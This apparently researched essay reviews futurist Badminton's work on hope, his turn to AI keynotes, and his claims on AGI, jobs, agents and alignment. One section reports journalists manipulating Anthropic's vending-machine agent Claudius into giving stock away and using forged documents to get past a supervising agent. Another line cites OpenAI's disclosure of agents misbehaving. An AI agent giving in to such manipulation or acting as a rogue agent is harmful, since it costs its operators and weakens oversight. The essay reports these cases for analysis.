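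Snyder found that people with high hope tend to think of more routes to a goal, switch more readily when one is blocked, and recover better from setbacks. People with low hope are more likely to fixate on the obstacle and lose motivation. These findings are about individuals and do not by themselves show that hope causes success, because people who have succeeded before have good reason to feel hopeful.

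Badminton applies the theory to organisations. In a December 2025 essay, he declares 2026 "The Hope Revolution", calls hope a "renewable energy for change", and writes that research has shown high-hope leadership to be a huge advantage in bold projects. He does not name a study of such projects. He also notes that people often use the language of hope when they discuss change at work, but this is little evidence of whether the change succeeds.

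For his claim to hold, hopeful managers would also have to make their teams more hopeful, a book or workshop would have to raise hope for more than a few hours, and the extra hope would have to produce better results. More hope might sometimes do harm by keeping a team loyal to a project it should abandon. An employee's agency also depends on budgets and permission from the company, which exercises in hope cannot supply.

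The slogan "hope is not a strategy" particularly annoys Badminton, who thinks it dismisses hope as folly. QOSHE's *Why hope is not a strategy, and what leaders should do instead* (2026), a column from February, defends the slogan and asks what happens "when an emotion becomes a business model". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since hope in Snyder's sense includes planning and is therefore closer to a strategy than the slogan implies. Badminton adds a safeguard he calls wisdom, meaning that an organisation should use its memory of what worked and what failed to judge which futures deserve attention. But when he describes hope as an energy, he is mostly talking about agency, which makes it easy to forget pathways, the planning part of hope.

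### What changed between the books

Badminton's turn to hope was more gradual than the titles suggest. He already calls himself a "hope engineer" in *Facing Our Futures*, in a passage that TD Magazine quotes. He was discussing the role with Socrates by February 2023, and Rodriguez Martinez and Goodwin used the title for him in April 2024. Hope became more important to his method in the second book, where it is the organising idea. In his summary of the first, it is one of many qualities taken from the futurist Thomas Lombardo, including courage, love, tenacity and temperance.

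The emphasis also moved from finding risks to getting things done. The first book recommends a chief futurist at board level, separate from the head of strategy, while the second is more concerned with the teams who carry out the plans. Both use signals, trends, scenarios and stories. Page Two's description of the second book does not mention dystopia, perhaps because a book about hope is easier to sell. Badminton said in 2023 that clients often asked him for something "motivational and positive", and he then had to persuade them that a talk about dark futures qualified.

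Independent reviews of the *Playbook* are hard to find about ten weeks after publication, and the praise on Page Two's website is promotional. In 2026, Speakers Associates still sells the Canvas to executives as a way to test their strategies against futures they would rather not consider.

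## How AI became central to his work

For most of Badminton's career as a futurist, AI was one subject among many, as it had been for the Vancouver Futurists. In 2024 it was still the subject of only one of his thirteen "Future of…" talks.

That year, though, he also picked three main keynotes for the coming season, including one on AI, "Exponential Humanity". For 2025 he offered four, with a new AI talk, "The AI Leader: Create Incredible Productivity, Profit & Growth", second on the list. For 2026 he offered five and listed "The AI Leader" first, ahead of the talk on hopeful futures, although his book on hope was due that September. In March 2026 he began "The CEO's guide to AI", a series of short articles on his website, now at least eleven instalments long.

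Demand probably explains most of this. In May 2024 he wrote that everyone in his audiences had heard of ChatGPT, and that typically 30 per cent had used it at work. The AI keynote is also closer to his other talks than its title suggests. In the 2025 programme, the stated aim of all four talks is to "ignite imagination, build anticipation" and develop empathy for how change will affect an industry, with "change" replaced by "A.I." in the AI talk. In that talk, he applies his usual signals, trends and scenarios to AI.

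### Who counts as an AI expert

In his May 2024 essay, Badminton mainly complained about other speakers. He wrote that many claimed to be AI experts, and guessed that fewer than 1 per cent could speak from experience about how hard the work is. He proposed three questions for testing them: whether they can explain in detail how a company creates, collects and prepares its data, whether they can explain how to train machine learning models and test them against uses that make or save money, and how an organisation would decide whether to trust the result.

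These are good questions, and his career best equips him to answer the first. He trained a small neural network on grammar as a student in 1996, then spent years working with customer data. That experience is relevant because poor data ruins many AI projects, but it didn't include building large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. He said that answering all three questions properly would take a PhD thesis rather than a keynote, so an event organiser can't easily use them to choose between speakers. By October 2025 his website described him as an "Artificial Intelligence expert".

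In the same essay, Badminton argued against three popular claims about AI: that everyone is already adopting it, that it will entirely change this or that industry, and that it will destroy millions of jobs. In his experience, large organisations had looked at AI, worried about errors and extra work, and were investing in the foundations first. He considered AI one more tool and preferred small successes in narrow uses, such as finding patterns that help to diagnose disease. He thought the biggest problem was accountability, because nobody could fully explain how a model reached its answer.

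Badminton also says he has published research on AI and mental health. No known paper or report under his name matches that description, so there is no method or finding to assess. His articles for chief executives are easier to check because they summarise other people's research and link to it.

### Machines that surpass people

His firmest statement about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, comes from the Gulf News interview. The interview is undated, but late 2022 or early 2023 is the best guess. The interviewer says Stephen Hawking warned "almost a decade ago" that AI could end the human race, and that warning dates from December 2014. The article also gives Badminton's client total as more than 300, the figure he was using in those years, and doesn't mention ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. An interviewer asking about AI much later than that would surely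 have brought it up.

When asked about the warning, Badminton laughed and said that Hawking "always loved a good joke". He called the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence "overstretched", but Gulf News printed no argument for his view.

It has aged badly. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that they can, by showing that fluid speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects who deserves credit for the idea, but the agents still completed a proof that mathematicians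 had failed to find for decades.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check every step of a proof, and the result does not show that machines are better than people at everything. But Badminton's doubt was general, and it is now very hard to defend in at least one field that people think demands the highest human intelligence.

His own position had already moved by March 2026, when he wrote enthusiastically about a paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do everything a human can, is a poor goal because humans are not very general. They propose instead "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Badminton concluded that human-level AI is "aiming too low". A machine that can learn to beat people at any important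 task sounds a lot like what he had laughed off in the interview, though he presents this as a correction to the hype about AGI.

Later that month he returned to scepticism when he wrote about ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize (2026) launched it on 25 March with a conversation in San Francisco between its creator, François Chollet, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The score falls steeply when an AI needs more actions than a human. If a human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 per cent, not 10. Humans could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1 per cent. Badminton concluded from this, "We are nowhere near AGI."

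The evidence for that conclusion was out of date after about eight months. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Badminton had warned of this possibility in his article by noting that scores on the previous version had risen from 3 to 77 per cent in under a year.

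Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that beating the test would not mean AGI had arrived, but that an unsolved test was good evidence that it had not. A high score therefore doesn't prove Badminton wrong about AGI, but he would need a different argument.

### Which jobs, and whose

Badminton's views on work have been more consistent. He told Gulf News that people overestimate the complete automation of jobs, and that humans and machines will work together in the future. He hoped software would take over collecting data and entering it into spreadsheets. He expected the other job losses to be in fairly low-skilled work, such as preparing fast food, driving trucks and taxis, and helping customers in shops. He also expected that people would come to pay extra for a taxi with a human driver.

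In the May 2024 essay, Badminton doubted that AI would destroy millions of jobs. He argued that total automation would need near-limitless computing power, energy and prepared data, and that new technology had increased the overall number of jobs during 300 years of industrial change. Neither argument fully rules out such losses, because millions of people can lose their jobs long before automation is total, and a growing economy may not help those who can no longer get hired. Badminton partly acknowledged this by recommending that readers look up Ned Ludd, the legendary leader of the English textile workers who broke machines.

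In March 2026 he summarised a study that complicates his earlier forecast. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records from ADP to compare workers by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI. After allowing for shocks to individual firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. Employment among experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people.

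The affected occupations included customer service and software development, which is not low-skilled work. Employment of software developers in that age group fell by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. The economists suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the rules and book-learning that people acquire early in a career, more easily than the judgement that comes with practice. This distinction differs from the one Badminton drew in the interview.

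He took the findings seriously and added that a firm that stops hiring juniors leaves its managers nobody to train, and may later have to pay a great deal for experienced staff because too few people entered the profession. He also asked how anyone becomes an expert if AI does all the entry-level work. This is one of the better passages in the series because it gives chief executives a selfish reason to keep hiring young people.

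His remedy is weaker. Employment held up in occupations where AI assists people, so he advises companies to give juniors AI tools and turn a 23-year-old into "the equivalent of a 30-year-old associate". But if AI lacks the judgement that takes years to acquire, AI tools won't give it to a beginner. Employment may also have held up in those occupations because of the kind of work involved, in which case a company can't simply choose assistance over replacement.

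### "Chaotic" agents in Minecraft and a newsroom

Badminton called 2025 the year of "CHAOTIC agentic AI". In an essay that December, he accused other futurists of repeating heavily funded technology companies' promises about AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction. He thought agents were good at very small tasks, which a company could chain together, but he considered the technology still experimental.

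The first is a simulation of a civilisation in the video game Minecraft, with up to 1,000 agents. Badminton attributes it to "RiseForge", but the start-up Altera created it and published it as Project Sid in autumn 2024, so it is not evidence of what kind of year 2025 was. Each agent ran several processes at once, including memory, social awareness, speech and movement. A central controller made the main decisions and passed them to the other processes, so that an agent would not promise to fetch wood while walking off to fish.

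Agents that began alike took up different roles, such as farmer or guard. In a second experiment, agents paid taxes into shared chests, and paid less after voting to change the tax law. In a third, agents playing priests of a parody religion spread it to other towns. The experiments on roles and taxes used only about 30 agents each, and the one on religion about 500. Project Sid is an odd example of chaos, because Altera's main point was that the agents organised themselves.

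The second example fits much better. In late 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and had Claudius, an agent version of Anthropic's model Claude, run it. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, while people filled the machine. Joanna Stern, the Journal's technology columnist, described how her colleagues persuaded it to give everything away. It also bought a PlayStation and a live fish, and it lost hundreds of dollars. Anthropic added a second agent to supervise it, but the journalists used forged company documents to get around that agent too.

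Badminton concluded that people will always try to confuse agents, so companies need security and guardrails, and that an AI project never works out of the box. Both are fair lessons, but the journalists were trying to break the system, so their success is weak evidence of how it would perform with ordinary customers. He also compared agents to logical, creative people "with zero empathy", which does not fit Claudius, because it gave in to almost anyone with a story.

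His call for guardrails looks better after the events of 2026. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October report, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. But he seems to have underestimated what agents can do. Only nine months after he wrote, ten thousand of them solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is well beyond a chain of very small tasks. Agents can evidently be very capable and still need watching, which makes guardrails more important than they would be if agents were as limited as he thought.

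He used to call AI one more tool in the kit, but he has since adjusted his advice. In March 2026 he told executives to treat AI as a copilot or as one contained part of a process, which he labelled his own inference from the ARC-AGI-3 results. Some time after early June he devoted an instalment to what companies should do when the software is the worker.

### Corporate power, security and alignment

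Badminton rarely directly discusses alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Most of the series concerns what people do, or fail to do, with AI. He has written about criminals using language models for cyberattacks and to trick employees, state-controlled media influencing what models produce, and complacent programmers who let AI write their code and barely check it.

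*What Magnifica Humanitas Means for CEOs and Executives* (2026), his guide to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, focuses mainly on corporate power. He highlights the Pope's warning that private companies now control platforms, data and computing power on a scale beyond the resources of many governments. He also covers the poorly paid people who label data and moderate content, and automation that leaves workers under surveillance and doing repetitive tasks. He had already raised concerns about surveillance in Gulf News, saying that a smart city should serve its people and not turn the data it gathers into a weapon.

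Badminton devotes one sentence of the guide to alignment, reporting the Pope's view that it is not enough if a few companies choose the values behind closed doors. This objection concerns who chooses the values and leaves aside the engineering question of whether a system will follow them.

The guide also omits the Pope's passage on lethal decisions, the one closest to something Badminton had said himself. In the Gulf News interview, he made one exception to his relaxed view of AI, saying the military "cannot just outsource the decision to hit the button". According to Fortune (2026), the Pope holds that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". Badminton mentions only human control over "consequential decisions" in general. He may have left the passage out because few of his readers command armed forces, but some companies on his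 client list, such as Thales, make weapons.

He comes closer to discussing alignment in his June 2026 article on a survey of AI risks by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The researchers asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rank the risks, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They used the Delphi method, questioning the experts anonymously over three rounds to see where opinions converged. The experts rated 24 risks, including misalignment, first assuming no new efforts to reduce them and then assuming that organisations take realistic, affordable measures.

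The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if no new efforts were made. Five stayed above that level even with the affordable measures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Badminton tells executives that such odds would be intolerable in other safety-critical industries.

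He does not treat the figures carefully enough. They are judgements, and a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or damage comparable to a collapse of democracy. A $100 billion loss is a far lower threshold than a million deaths, so a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophe" may mostly be a chance of an expensive disaster. Comparing it with the limits engineers set for a dam that could drown a town is therefore strained.

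MIT Sloan also reports that the surveyed experts considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave AI developers and governing bodies the main responsibility for addressing them. Badminton warns companies not to use this as an excuse for inaction. He says they should assume that the model they buy is imperfect and add their own monitoring, controls and human oversight. This is sound advice for guarding against misaligned systems as well as misused ones, though he mentions misalignment only in his list of the 24 risks.

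### Warnings and sales

In the same June article, Badminton urges leaders to resist the race to deploy AI when it compromises safety, and suggests that companies that earn trust may have an advantage over those that move fastest. A few lines below, his biography advertises "The AI Leader" and its "incredible productivity, profit and growth" as "the level up for the modern CEO". The same promotion follows his article on the Pope, who wants companies to judge themselves by the dignity of work as well as by output.

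The two messages are compatible, because a company that prepares its data, tests its systems and keeps people in charge may well get more from AI than one that rushes. Badminton has argued roughly this since 2024. In an unsigned testimonial, Verizon said that his views on AI left people "starting to shift the way they approach future product framing", which suggests he gave the audience something to think about. But he offers no figures showing that clients' productivity or profit rose after they followed his advice, so he has not fully supported the claim in the keynote's title.

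The sales copy has also become less cautious as AI has moved up his list. His description of the 2025 talk listed the promised benefits of AI, from higher productivity to solving some of the world's greatest challenges, and then added, "If only it was so easy." The 2026 description drops that sentence.
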